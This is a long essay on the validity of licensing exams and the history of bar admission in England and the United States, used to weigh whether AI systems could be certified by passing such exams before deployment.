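# Licensing by Examination as a Precedent for Certifying AI Systems: The Bar Exam's History and Evidence

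## What a licensing exam is supposed to show

A bar examination tests people's legal knowledge and reasoning before a court or professional body admits them to practice law. Most American states require law graduates to pass one, and physicians, nurses and architects take similar exams. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States has more than 1,100 licensed occupations, covering about 30 percent of workers. Some people now propose requiring AI systems to pass a comparable exam before they may give legal or medical help, or before a developer releases them at all.

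If an AI system passes the bar exam, the result shows at least that it can answer those questions, under those conditions, well enough to pass. Any further conclusion, such as that it would advise a client soundly or that a court should allow it to try, depends on an argument. Specialists in testing have worked out that argument in some detail for human candidates, and it has more steps than most people who quote exam results seem to suppose.

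### Licenses and the system around them

A license is legal permission that a person must have before doing something. A certification is an organization's statement that a person or system meets a standard, and the law may or may not require it. American medicine keeps the two fairly distinct. A state board licenses a physician to practice medicine in general, and a specialty board may later certify the same physician as a plastic surgeon, after more training and another exam. In other fields, the labels can mislead. Schoolteachers hold a "certification" that, as Margolis and colleagues note, works as a license because teachers must have it. Accreditation applies to schools. An accrediting body approves a law school's program but does not vouch for individual graduates.

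These distinctions apply fairly easily to software. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a policy document from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes a voluntary certification that could help buyers navigate the AI market. It treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing.

For lawyers, licensing combines an exam and its cut score (the lowest passing score) with training in a school, a law office or both, a character check, in some places a period of supervised work, and discipline for misconduct after admission. Michael Kane, then director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes most American bar exam questions, explains in *The Role of Licensure Tests* why a state might want both a school and an exam. Law teachers observe a student for years and across many kinds of work, but their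 standards differ between schools and even within one. An exam gives every candidate the same tasks, but it lasts only a day or two and tests fewer skills. The character check looks for things that neither would reveal, such as a felony or a serious lie.

People with a stake in this division of labor dispute it. Many law and medical faculties hold that graduation from an accredited program should be enough for a license. Their critics answer that schools depend on tuition and so have a reason to keep weak students. Practitioners who defend the exam face the suspicion that they are using it to keep competitors out. Both suspicions may be fair, but they don't show whether the exam does what its sponsors claim.

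### Validity belongs to a use

That last question concerns validity, which has a narrower meaning in testing than in ordinary speech. The usual authority is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME) publish jointly. The *Standards* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A claim that the bar exam is valid must therefore specify how its scores are interpreted and used. Courts use the scores to decide whom to admit, accreditors use pass rates to judge law schools, and an employer might use scores to choose among applicants. Each use rests on different claims, so evidence for one may do little to support another.

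The *Standards* also require anyone who uses a test for a purpose its developer never supported to supply the evidence for that use. Giving a lawyers' exam to a machine and reading the result as a sign of readiness to practice looks like a clear example. US government work on AI testing has moved in a similar direction. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft method in August 2026 for organizations to build evaluations around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

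### From an answer sheet to admission

Kane insisted that anyone who relies on a score should write out every inference between the answers and the decision, then look for the weak ones. Margolis and colleagues list four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation, and the final interpretation or use. A hypothetical candidate, Ruth, can illustrate them. In one question on her exam, a supplier delivers late under a written contract, and Ruth must choose among four courses of action for the buyer.

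Scoring turns Ruth's answers into a number. She gets a point for picking the second option, which matches the answer key, and a grader scores her essays against a guide. The evidence for this step is mostly procedural. Experts must agree that the keyed answer is clearly the best of the four, graders must apply the guide consistently, and Ruth must not have seen the questions beforehand.

Generalization takes her from the score on this set of questions to her ability on all the questions of that kind that the examiners might have set. Ruth may have been lucky that late delivery came up and mortgages did not. The remedy is a long test that samples the subject broadly, and the evidence is reliability: how far a score would stay the same if the same candidate took an equivalent test again. Specialists express it as a coefficient between 0 and 1. It compares the standard error, which is the typical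 variation in one person's score from one version of the test to the next, with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores differ across candidates:

reliability = 1 − (standard error)² ÷ (standard deviation)²

A standard error one third the size of the standard deviation gives a reliability of about 0.89. For decisions with serious consequences, Kane (2009) wants a reliability of at least 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9. Kane reports that the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), the 200-question multiple-choice test that most states have used, had a reliability of about 0.9. The essays and practical tasks had a reliability of only about 0.7, which means a standard error of more than half the standard deviation. A sensible average of the two parts had a reliability slightly above 0.9. The written part therefore added little reliability, but Kane defended it because it tests skills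 that multiple-choice questions miss. He also warned against reading too much into consistency, using the example of a stopped watch, which is perfectly consistent but right only twice a day.

Extrapolation, the step from performance on test tasks to performance in real practice, is much harder to support. A real buyer comes to Ruth's office with half the paperwork, does not know that his problem is one of contract law, and forgets to mention the email in which he agreed to a later date, and Ruth has no list of four answers to choose from. The usual evidence starts with a practice analysis, a survey of what new lawyers do and what they need to know to do it. It can show that the tested knowledge comes up often and that mistakes about it hurt clients. That makes the questions relevant, but it does not show whether Ruth will do in her office what she knew to do in the exam hall. Margolis and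 colleagues concede that a right answer in an artificial setting does not guarantee the right action in practice.

The last step is to decide whether to admit Ruth, given what the authorities now believe about her readiness. They need reason to think that the cut score is reasonable and that the other requirements cover what the exam leaves out. They also need a view about mistakes, because some candidates pass who should have failed and others fail who should have passed. No one can tell which candidates near the cut score were misjudged. How many false passes a state should tolerate depends on the harm an unqualified practitioner can do.

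An argument built this way is no stronger than its weakest step. Raising the MBE's reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 would not make a doubtful extrapolation more credible.

### Why not watch the candidate work?

Examiners would have to extrapolate much less if they observed Ruth with real clients, and Kane grants that this would be the natural approach. He objects that people perform unevenly from task to task, so a fair verdict needs many observations. His most striking evidence comes from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which spent three years trying to build a reliable bedside assessment of medical students. When two observers rated the same student, each with a different patient, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Because the observer and the patient changed together, the result cannot show which of them caused the disagreement, but either would make a few observed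 cases a poor basis for a license.

A long clerkship, in which a candidate trains under a practicing lawyer, provides many more observations. Kane worries that the work comes from one office and seldom includes high-risk matters, and that each supervisor applies their own standard to someone they see every day. These are reasons to distrust a supervisor's verdict as a measurement, but they have no bearing on how much the candidate learned.

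### Content evidence and criterion evidence

Two kinds of evidence can support the claim that an exam is relevant to practice. Content evidence is expert judgment, backed by surveys of practitioners, that the questions represent the knowledge and skill the work requires. Criterion evidence compares scores with an outcome outside the test (the criterion), such as rated performance or a disciplinary record. Colleges use criterion evidence to validate admission tests when they compare scores with first-year grades.

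Licensing exams rest mainly on content evidence, a choice that *What the Bar Examination Must Achieve* (Kane, 2012) defends. Legal work is so varied that no one has a good general measure of its quality, and ratings specific to one field, such as criminal defense, would require a separate study for every field. The more basic obstacle is that people who fail are not allowed to practice, so researchers cannot compare their work with that of people who passed, which is the comparison that matters most.

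The last point is correct but proves less than it may appear to, because researchers can still ask whether, among those who passed, higher scorers do better work. A study of new lawyers in Nevada has done so. Margolis and colleagues report that Quebec physicians' scores on licensing and certification exams were still related to the quality of their preventive care and disease management four to seven years later. Voluntary certification allows a better comparison, because uncertified physicians still treat patients. In one study, heart attack patients treated by a board-certified internist or cardiologist had 19 percent lower mortality than those treated by an uncertified one. In another, certified internists were five times less likely to face discipline than uncertified ones.

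Physicians who seek a certificate may be more diligent to begin with, or may work in better hospitals, and a correlation cannot fully separate those advantages from whatever the exam measures. Rebecca Lipner, the first author of the discipline study, also co-wrote the chapter that reports it and works for the board that issues the certificate. Kane gives little room to correlations of this sort because the criterion then needs its own validity argument. Someone has to show, for instance, that disciplinary records track competence. That demand is reasonable, but it also suits an exam's sponsors, since it leaves the step from test to practice resting largely on the judgment of experts whom the sponsors convene.

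### A minimum standard

Because the evidence is thin, Kane claims only that a bar exam measures knowledge and skills that are necessary, but not sufficient, for good practice. Knowing contract law will not make a lawyer a good negotiator, but a lawyer who doesn't know it puts clients at risk. Failing the exam is therefore much stronger evidence that a candidate would practice badly than passing is that they would practice well. A candidate who cannot apply a legal rule to a short, clear set of facts will probably not manage it when a client is confused and an email is missing, but passing does not rule out laziness, dishonesty or being bad with people.

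A licensing exam is meant to show whether candidates meet a minimum standard, not to rank practitioners. An employer with three vacancies and fifty applicants wants a test that ranks the applicants. A licensing authority has no fixed number of places and only needs to decide who passes, so its exam needs to be precise near the cut score. If Ruth passes by sixty points and her classmate by two, the state treats them alike, and the usual evidence for the exam doesn't show that Ruth is the better lawyer.

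### The machine as candidate

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the parameters through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them using large amounts of data. A language model, the kind that could take a bar exam, receives text and produces text. An AI system is the product a company builds around a model by adding instructions, search tools and safeguards. Deployment means making that system available for real use.

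Ruth takes the exam after years of law school and still faces a character check, and Kane's modest interpretation of her score assumes both. A model has neither the schooling nor the check, so anyone who treats its score as a license is relying on the exam alone to justify that license.

The other difference is how many clients one mistaken pass can affect. A model's parameters can run on many computers at once, so identical copies can serve thousands of clients in the same hour. If the examiners pass Ruth by mistake, her errors reach only her own clients, whereas a model passed by mistake has the same weakness in every copy. A state's tolerance for false passes was based on the harm one person could do in a career, so a state that used the exam for machines would have to reconsider how many false passes to accept.

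## England: from training in the Inns of Court to compulsory exams

The first written exam that English law students had to pass began in 1836, for solicitors. Students could become barristers without any exam in law until 1872. Solicitors kept their apprenticeship and added exams to it, while barristers had by then lost an old system of teaching and testing. This history does not fit well with the usual account, in which apprenticeship had failed and exams repaired it.

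Barristers argue cases in the higher courts and advise on difficult points of law. Solicitors deal with clients directly, prepare cases, and handle work such as wills and house sales. In earlier centuries, many solicitors were called attorneys. A barrister must belong to one of the four Inns of Court (Lincoln's Inn, Gray's Inn, the Inner Temple and the Middle Temple), the London societies that "call" people to the bar, or make them barristers.

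### Moots, readings and dinners

The Inns began as large houses that lawyers shared when they came to London for the court terms, and teaching grew out of this shared life. Smith (2015), in *The Legal Education*, tentatively traces organized teaching to the 1340s, while Middle Temple's *Education and Training* dates the founding of the Inns to the early fifteenth century.

Students learned mainly from two exercises, readings and moots. A reading was a lecture by a senior member of the Inn, often on the text of a statute. A moot was a mock court argument over a legal problem, held in the Inn's dining hall, which was set up with a bar like a courtroom's. The word "barrister" originally meant a student who had completed these exercises. Students needed at least seven years after joining an Inn to be ready for call to the bar. Their teachers were practicing lawyers, some of whom became judges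 and came back to teach.

The moots therefore both taught and tested students. A student argued before people who could recognize good argument, on a task close to the real work, so the test resembled practice much more closely than a multiple-choice exam does. By 1590, when a court confirmed that only barristers of an Inn could appear as advocates, the title was both a qualification and a license. Middle Temple, which as an Inn is not a neutral judge of its own teaching, attributes that monopoly partly to the thoroughness of the training.

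The same account dates the breakdown of the system to the Civil War in 1642. Smith finds that the decline had already begun, because senior lawyers could earn more from clients than from lecturing, and students skipped lectures to do paid work. Middle Temple's *The Creation of Professional Standards in Legal Education* (2022) says that readings continued in some form until about 1680. The legal historian William Holdsworth, whom Smith quotes, judged that public teaching of English law then stopped for nearly a century and a half.

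The Inns still called people to the bar. A student had to show that he was respectable, pay fees, remain a member for a certain number of years, perform the old exercises as a formality, and eat a set number of dinners in hall. The dinners replaced the old duty to live in the Inn and were meant to let students learn from the experienced lawyers at their table. But an Inn could count dinners much more easily than it could find out whether anyone had learned anything at them. Charles Dickens, who joined the Middle Temple in 1839, described qualifying as "bolting a bad dinner in a party of four" whose members distrusted one another.

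Students who wanted to learn some law read books, watched trials, formed debating societies, or worked in a barrister's chambers. This last arrangement, known as reading in chambers, was the informal forerunner of pupillage. Oxford set up a chair in English law in 1758, and its first holder, William Blackstone, wrote a successful book but lectured to sparse audiences. University College London began teaching law in 1828 and also struggled to attract students. Students had little reason to attend because they could practice without a degree or an exam.

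### From the 1846 committee to the 1872 exam

Pressure for change came from inside the Inns as well as from Parliament. In 1845 the barrister Richard Bethell led a Middle Temple committee that planned lectures and wanted to make attendance a condition of call to the bar, but Lincoln's Inn resisted and the plan did not spread to all four Inns. The next year, Parliament was considering an inquiry into legal education in Dublin, and the radical politician Henry Warburton got England added to it. The Select Committee concluded that "no Legal Education, worthy of the name, of a public nature" was available in England or Ireland.

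That verdict applied only to education "of a public nature." The committee was condemning the lack of organized teaching and did not propose ending training in law offices or barristers' chambers. Smith describes its plan as an early version of training in stages, with general principles taught at a university before practical training. The committee also wanted an exam before entry to an Inn and a qualifying exam before call. Its witnesses all agreed that the existing system was inadequate. Their agreement shows that legal education had a poor reputation, but it does not measure the harm to clients. Bethell and his fellow reformers had also lobbied the committee.

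In 1852 the Inns created the Council of Legal Education to run lectures and exams for all four Inns. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Attorney General told the Commons that April that students would need either a certificate of having attended a course of lectures or proof of having passed a public examination. The exams, first held in 1853, were therefore optional. In June the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Campbell, told the Lords that he had always thought English legal education "disgracefully bad" and was glad of the first step. Two other peers in the same Hansard exchange, Lyndhurst and Brougham, wanted the exam to be compulsory.

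In 1854 a Royal Commission on the question heard arguments that people still make about licensing exams. The Inns' new lecturers said that students would not get the full benefit of lectures unless an exam followed, but that it "should not be severe". Other witnesses predicted that students would acquire only superficial knowledge of no practical use. Some feared that an exam would deter worthy men who wanted the title of barrister for its social standing. The commissioners firmly supported exams and pointed out that solicitors and clergymen already had to pass them. They valued time spent in chambers, but thought that it left out jurisprudence and legal history, and that students would get more from it if they learned general principles first. They also argued that the Inns owed it to the public to provide an education because nobody could practice at the bar without going through an Inn.

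A preliminary exam followed in 1859, but the final exam stayed optional. In an 1864 debate, a speaker recorded in Hansard conceded that a compulsory exam was not very important "taken by itself", but called it the "indispensable complement" of teaching, because without it the lectures would continue to have almost no effect. In his view, an exam is useful largely because it makes candidates study, and the failed courses at Oxford and London support him.

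The final exam became compulsory in 1872, seventeen years after the commission reported, and the immediate cause may have been a threat to the Inns' control. In July 1871 Sir Roundell Palmer asked the Commons to support a General School of Law, whose exams all new barristers and solicitors would have to pass. Gray's Inn and the Middle Temple approved. The Inner Temple and Lincoln's Inn refused to educate barristers and solicitors together or to give up control of the bar's training, and they changed their own rules to require an exam before call to the bar. The Solicitors' Journal's *General School of Law*, an editorial from that month, described the change as an attempt to weaken the reformers' case. The journal was a solicitors' publication, and solicitors' societies backed the scheme, so its account of the benchers' motives is partisan, but the timing is consistent with it. Middle Temple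 itself describes the early compulsory questions as undemanding, a compromise with the more reactionary members of the bar.

### Crackanthorpe's verdict

Montague Crackanthorpe, a Queen's Counsel (a senior barrister), later testified that compulsory exams had not visibly changed ability at the bar but had kept out the grossly ignorant. One could expect little more from an easy exam. Kane makes a similarly modest claim for modern exams, that they test for a necessary minimum.

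This is weak evidence. An experienced barrister would probably notice a large change in the standard of advocacy, but he could easily miss a small one, and for many years after 1872 much of the bar had qualified under the old rules. The barristers he saw most often were also the ones solicitors chose to hire. Solicitors had good reason to avoid incompetent advocates before there was any exam, so the exam may have changed who was admitted to the bar more than it changed the advocacy seen in court.

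His claim about the grossly ignorant is hard to test because, as Kane noted, people who fail never practice. The exam may also have led some ignorant students to study harder and pass, which would be a benefit, but a different one from keeping them out. Lectures and university law degrees expanded over the same decades, so even a clear improvement could have had several causes. The testimony is evidence against a claim that the exam transformed the profession, but it doesn't show how many bad or good lawyers the exam kept out.

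### Articles of clerkship

Solicitors came to exams earlier than barristers and by a different route. Complaints about them were already loud in 1700, when the diarist John Evelyn noted that the House of Commons had voted to reduce the "exorbitant number of attorneys", who were eating up people's estates and provoking them to sue. *Regulation of the Profession* (2016), a chapter of Robert Robson's history of the eighteenth-century attorney, describes the failed attempts to address these complaints. A bill to cut their numbers got no further than its second reading in 1701. In 1704 the judges ordered every attorney to join an Inn, but the barristers kept them out of the Inns of Court, and the lesser Inns of Chancery were in decline.

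Parliament then regulated training through the Act for the better Regulation of Attornies and Solicitors, which historians date to 1728 or 1729. It required clerks to serve five years under articles, a written contract that bound them to a practicing attorney. Parliament later made the act permanent through a tax law, *An Act for granting to His Majesty several Rates and Duties*. The National Archives' *Court of Common Pleas* catalogs the surviving contracts, which record the clerk's name and home, his parent's occupation, and sometimes the premium his family paid the attorney to take him. American law offices trained clerks in a similar way.

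Clerkship suited the work of an attorney, who needed to know the forms of legal process and how to apply them to all sorts of situations. *The Making of an Attorney* (2016), another of Robson's chapters, describes the occasional lectures in the Inns of Chancery as totally inadequate for teaching this. Attorneys still had a bad reputation, and Ellenberger (2019) quotes the historian Harry Kirk's view that being an attorney disqualified a man from decent society through much of the eighteenth century. But that reputation is weak evidence that clerkship taught badly. Parliament complained in 1700 that there were too many attorneys and that they stirred up lawsuits for profit, which even an attorney with an excellent knowledge of procedure could do.

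The weak point was the final check, the judges' scrutiny of attorneys that the act also required. William Hickey wrote in his memoirs that in 1775 a judge who was an old friend of his father examined him over breakfast. The judge asked how he liked the law, how long he had been out of his clerkship, and two or three similar questions, then signed his certificate. Hickey took his oath in court that day. One memoir cannot establish how most judges behaved, but it does show that a judge could meet the legal requirement without testing a candidate's knowledge of the law.

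A written exam replaced this sort of inspection in 1836. The Solicitors Act of 1843 gave the exam a basis in statute, under the judges' control, and made the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, the regulator of solicitors. The 1846 committee described the exam as only "a guarantee against absolute incompetency", and Crackanthorpe later said something similar about the bar's exam. The Law Society took control of the solicitors' exams in 1877.

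In the *Solicitors Act 1877*, Parliament tied the exams closely to clerkship. The Act defined the preliminary exam as a test of general knowledge for people about to enter articles of clerkship. The intermediate exam measured the progress clerks had made "during their articles" in acquiring the knowledge they needed. The final exam covered the candidate's "articles and service" as well as his fitness and capacity to do a solicitor's work.

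Smith reports that articles varied widely in quality and left clerks little time or energy for study. These problems mattered more once clerks had to pass exams. The Law Society responded by letting clerks take time off to prepare, and in 1903 it opened its own School of Law. From 1922 new solicitors also needed a year of academic study, but law graduates and clerks who had served for ten years were exempt.

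### Training and exams today

Both branches still combine exams with practical training. An aspiring barrister completes an academic stage, takes a bar course with its own assessments, and then spends a year in pupillage under an experienced barrister. According to Middle Temple, the pupil spends the first six months shadowing barristers in court, drafting documents, attending client meetings and taking an advocacy course. If the supervisor approves that work, the pupil can represent clients in court under supervision for the second six months.

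Pupillage is harder to obtain than a pass on the bar course. The Bar Standards Board's *Fewer than half of UK Bar students gain pupillage* reports an overall pass rate of 78 percent for the course, but only 41 percent of UK students had obtained pupillage five years after enrolling. The rate ranged from 11 percent at one course provider to 67 percent at another. A student who passes every exam may still never practice because no chambers or other organization offered a place. The board, which regulates barristers, plans a full review of the system in the coming year.

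Since November 2021, solicitors have had a new central exam, the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE). Candidates must also complete two years of qualifying work experience, the successor to articles. The first part, SQE1, tests legal knowledge with 360 multiple-choice questions in two papers, and SQE2 tests practical skills in written and oral tasks. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) wanted a more consistent standard and more varied routes into the profession. The SQE is meant to show that a candidate is competent to practice, whereas the course it replaced was meant to show that a student was ready to begin training. The regulator therefore relies more on the exam than it did before, although it still requires work experience.

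Not everyone needs the work experience. The SRA's *Report on the fourth full year of the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE)* (2026) counts roughly 10,000 people who had become solicitors by the end of 2025 after taking one or both parts of the exam. More than half of them, 5,374, were already qualified lawyers, in England and Wales or abroad, and were exempt because the regulator treats their earlier training and practice as enough.

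In January 2026, 53 percent of the 7,863 candidates who completed SQE1 passed, as did 58 percent of those taking it for the first time, according to the SRA's *SQE1 January 2026 results published* (2026). SQE2, which candidates take later, has a much higher pass rate. In April 2026, 83 percent of 2,966 candidates passed it, according to Legal Cheek's *SQE2 pass rate climbs again to 83%* (2026). The lowest SQE1 pass rate in the exam's first four years was 41 percent, in July 2025. The SRA attributes that result to a record share of candidates retaking the exam and a weaker group of first-time candidates, and says the standard did not change.

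Solicitor apprentices, who combine paid legal work with study, have passed the exams at higher rates than candidates overall. Solicitor News reports that about 71 percent of apprentices who had taken SQE1 had passed it, against 66 percent of all candidates. On SQE2 the figures were 93 and 85 percent. Employers choose their apprentices, so the difference may reflect selection as much as what apprentices learn at work. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that office training and exams are rival ways of producing lawyers.

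Critics object to the SQE's cost and pressure and question its fairness. The two parts together cost £5,092 for 2026–27. White candidates and those from ethnic minorities still get different results, as they did under the old course. Research the SRA commissioned from the University of Exeter traced the gap to several interrelated causes, including schooling and access to legal work experience. The SRA says the exam is valid and reliable and separates competent candidates from those who are not. It bases this on statistics from Kaplan, the company that runs the exam, as well as an independent reviewer and its own quality checks. None of these compares exam results with how the new solicitors later performed at work.

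From January 2027 the SRA will cut SQE1 from 360 questions to 340, which gives candidates about 108 seconds per question instead of 102. The College of Legal Practice, which prepares people for the exam, said this would not solve the larger problem of preparing for two demanding papers at once (Rose, 2026, *SRA gives SQE1 candidates extra six seconds per question*). In November the SRA proposed letting candidates take the two papers at separate sittings. It also wants to drop the limit of three attempts in six years because candidates find the third attempt so stressful (Rose, 2026, *Less pressure, more resits*). It sees "very minimal risk" that unlimited attempts would let people pass by luck, and cites research from other fields in which candidates kept improving up to their tenth attempt.

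## The United States: from law-office clerkship to written exams

Until the late nineteenth century, most American lawyers trained as clerks in a lawyer's office, much as English attorneys did under articles. Before a court admitted them, they usually had to answer questions from a judge or a few local lawyers. Americans therefore had bar exams from colonial times, though the exams were seldom hard. Written exams spread after 1890 and replaced these short interviews, while the clerkship gave way mainly to law school.

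### Inside a clerkship

A clerkship was a private contract. Under the usual terms, as *Early American Legal Education* (Moline, 2004) describes them, the lawyer promised instruction and sometimes board and lodging, and the student paid a fee and worked as a clerk and general assistant. The student was also supposed to read a planned course of law books, summarize them in a notebook, and watch lawyers at work, but in practice he spent long days copying deeds, wills and mortgages, and also fetched fuel and swept the office.

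The fee could be substantial. *Reading the Law in the Office of Calvin Fletcher* (Bryant, 2001) reports that around 1840 the bar association of Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston, made its members charge each clerk $150 a year. Harvard's law school charged $100. The clerk's labor had value too, because someone had to write out every document by hand. But teaching took time from the client work that earned the lawyer his living, and he kept the fee and the labor however little the clerk learned.

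Clerks also had few books. John Adams, the future president, trained in the 1750s with James Putnam of Worcester, whose fifteen or so volumes made up one of the largest private law libraries in Massachusetts. The book clerks studied most was the English judge Edward Coke's 1628 commentary on land law. It had no index and mixed basic rules with obscure technicalities. Joseph Story, later a Supreme Court justice, recalled weeping over it.

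### What the clerks complained about

William Livingston, a clerk in New York, wrote in 1745 that most lawyers did not care about their clerks' future. He thought it absurd to expect anyone to learn law by "a perpetual copying of precedents." His mentor dismissed him for sending a newspaper two letters, one attacking the clerkship system and the other mocking the mentor's wife. Peter Van Schaack, who clerked in Albany, spent hours searching books for what a competent lawyer could have explained in three minutes. He knew only one or two lawyers in town who treated their clerks tolerably. After two years in Putnam's office, Adams still could not draft a writ, the document that starts a lawsuit, and he blamed Putnam's neglect.

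Thomas Jefferson studied under George Wythe, one of the best teachers in the colonies, but still concluded that the work clerks did was worth more than the instruction they got. In 1837 a Virginia law student, William Clarke, wrote that eminent lawyers had no time to teach even if they wanted to.

Nobody surveyed clerks, so we can't know what share of them were poorly trained. These complaints span more than ninety years and come from New York, Massachusetts and Virginia, so neglect was probably not just a local problem. Livingston and Van Schaack both described it as normal. But historians know about several of these clerks because they became famous, and ambitious, college-educated young men may have found copying harder to bear than most. Their later careers also show that a neglected clerk could become a good lawyer, though perhaps by teaching himself.

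Some mentors taught well. John Quincy Adams wrote in his diary that Theophilus Parsons of Massachusetts always answered questions fully. So many students wanted to train with Parsons that in 1800 a court rule limited every law office to three at a time. Lawyers like him began to teach more and practice less, and the first American law schools grew out of their offices. The best known, Tapping Reeve's school in Litchfield, Connecticut, ran from 1784 to 1833 and examined its students every week.

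Calvin Fletcher, the Indianapolis lawyer whose diary Bryant studied, trained at least a dozen clerks before he left practice in 1845. He apparently charged no fee, and about once a week he had them recite from William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the standard introduction to English law. But as his practice grew, they spent more time copying letters and running errands. One clerk, Daniel Pratt, rode four days to Cincinnati with $5,000 of collected debts in his saddlebags. Another, Simon Yandes, stopped clerking in May to study for an exam in the fall.

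Fletcher's office was probably one of the better ones, though much of the evidence for that comes from Fletcher himself. If even a conscientious teacher's clerks had to stop working in order to study, the trouble came partly from the clerkship arrangement itself, not only from lazy or selfish mentors. The lawyer needed the clerk's labor most when business was good, which was also when he had the least time to teach.

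### How legislatures dropped the training requirement

Poor teaching gave students a reason to prefer a law school if they could find one, but it does not explain why so many states had no training requirement. According to Moline, every colony had fairly strict admission rules by 1776, and clerkships normally lasted four to seven years, or less for college graduates. Alfred Reed, who studied legal education for the Carnegie Foundation, found in *Training for the Public Profession of the Law* (1921) that 14 of 19 states and territories required a fixed period of training in 1800, 11 of 30 in 1840, and 9 of 39 in 1860.

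The share fell from 74 percent to 23 percent, but the number of places with a requirement fell by only five. Much of the drop in share came from the addition of twenty states and territories, few of which can have had such a rule. Even if all fourteen places that originally had a requirement had kept it and no newcomer had adopted one, the share would have dropped to 36 percent. Reed also counted legal requirements, and the custom of clerking could outlast them. Fletcher's clerks in Indiana usually stayed about three years, though no law required it.

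Hostility to lawyers after the Revolution helps explain the repeals. *The American Legal Profession* (Chroust, 1971) describes a postwar depression in which most people met lawyers as debt collectors. Pamphleteers wanted to abolish the profession, and in 1786 the town of Braintree, Massachusetts, resolved to crush or at least restrain it. Massachusetts passed laws in 1785, 1786 and 1790 that let people who were not lawyers practice. Chroust takes the lawyers' side and relies heavily on angry pamphlets, which are better evidence of public feeling than of policy. He also notes that some legislatures tried to set educational requirements for lawyers, so the same hostility could also lead to more regulation.

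By the 1830s the objection had become a matter of democratic principle. The followers of President Andrew Jackson opposed formal educational requirements for holding office or practicing law. Indiana went as far as any state when its 1851 constitution entitled every voter of good moral character to practice in all the state's courts. At the time, 22 percent of the population could not read.

Indiana's delegates did not ask for better training, so bad teaching in law offices was presumably not their main worry. Office training suited the democratic mood quite well because it required no college or degree, and it remained the usual way into the profession for decades. Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, cites an estimate that only 20 percent of lawyers practicing in 1891 had attended law school.

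### A few minutes with a judge

Where the law required no training, the only checks were a certificate of good character and an exam, which was often trivial. Judges differed on how much law a candidate needed to know. Markovic describes candidates answering cursory questions from a local judge for six or seven minutes. An Illinois judge asked one candidate, a former butcher, about brandy, Blackstone, and who wrote Shakespeare's works.

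The most famous lenient examiner was Abraham Lincoln. Kiefer, in *The History of the U.S. Bar Exam, Part I*, retells Jonathan Birch's recollection of meeting Lincoln in a hotel room in the 1850s. Lincoln asked how many books Birch had read, what a contract was, and a few other basic questions. He then told stories about his early practice and gave Birch a letter recommending him to a judge. Birch had not realized that he was taking an exam. The meeting was much like William Hickey's breakfast with an English judge in 1775.

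Lincoln had invited Birch and several others to apply in Springfield because another Illinois district had just raised its requirements for work experience. If candidates can choose where to apply and the license is valid elsewhere, the easiest examiner sets the standard for everyone, even if an examiner in another town is stricter.

Patrick Henry's exam in colonial Virginia went wrong in another way, because the examiners found that he knew little law and admitted him anyway. After six weeks of reading, Henry called separately on four leading lawyers he had chosen himself, needing signatures from two. Wythe asked a few basic questions and refused to sign. Robert Nichols signed after Henry promised to study more. John Randolph thought Henry very ignorant of the law but signed because he expected him to learn. Henry became one of Virginia's leading advocates, so Randolph was right about his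 talent, but the rule required examiners to judge whether he was fit to practice at the time.

Some early exams were real tests. Fletcher recorded no failures among his own clerks, but on the day one of them passed, the court rejected another candidate, the brother of Indiana's secretary of state. Alexander Hamilton, who had no clerkship and about five months to prepare, compiled a 177-page manual of New York court procedure to help him pass. Lawyers mostly taught procedure to their clerks without writing it down, so Hamilton had to gather that knowledge himself.

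A committee of New Jersey lawyers surveyed bar admission across the country in *Report of the Committee on Examinations and Admission to the Bar* (Beasley, Keasbey and colleagues, 1901). They found that before 1890 only New Hampshire and Wisconsin had a statewide system that ensured more than a meager legal education. Elsewhere, a court typically named examiners for a single term, sometimes from the lawyers who happened to be in the room. These examiners worked without pay or preparation. Some states held no exam unless the court ordered one, and in some a license from one local court was valid in all the state's other local courts.

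Benjamin Silliman, a New York lawyer, told Columbia's law graduates in 1867 that office training and the exam were both bad. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Emergence of Law Schools in New York State* quotes his speech. He said attorneys could not give students' work any real attention, and then "a formal and superficial examination" passed them to the bar. His audience had just paid for law school and would have welcomed this view, but the clerks' letters and the New Jersey survey support both criticisms.

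### Diploma privilege

Easy exams also hurt law schools. A student who could pass with a few months of reading had little reason to pay for lectures, and Harvard's law school averaged fewer than nine students a year in its first twelve years. The early lecturers at Oxford and University College London also had trouble attracting students.

Law schools therefore asked legislatures for diploma privilege, which let their graduates practice without taking a bar exam. Markovic traces the first to Virginia in 1842, for graduates of William and Mary and the University of Virginia. Louisiana, Mississippi, Georgia, New York and others followed. Sixteen jurisdictions had the privilege at its peak, and thirty-two had it at some point. Kiefer dates the start to the 1870s, but the earlier date is more convincing because Markovic names the year and the two colleges.

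The privilege replaced a judge's brief assessment with that of a faculty that had known the student longer, but its value depended on what the school taught. In 1875, according to Beasley and colleagues, nearly a quarter of the country's 43 law schools offered a one-year course, most of the others offered two years, and only one offered three. A graduate with the privilege might have studied law for much less time than one of Fletcher's clerks.

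In 1875 the Association of the Bar of the City of New York called on the state to end diploma privilege and set up a written exam under a permanent board. Local law courses lasted only nine to twelve months, so the association's complaint about legal education was fair, but its members also stood to gain if fewer graduates were admitted. JURIST's *The Diploma Privilege Manifesto*, an opinion piece that favors the privilege, notes that the country was in a depression and that members were complaining about a "flood of lawyers." It adds that the association expected to control the board in practice.

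### Written exams and permanent boards

Massachusetts offered the first written bar exam in 1855, at first only to candidates who could not take the oral one. The written exam became compulsory in Boston's county in 1876. Most other states adopted written exams between 1890 and 1920.

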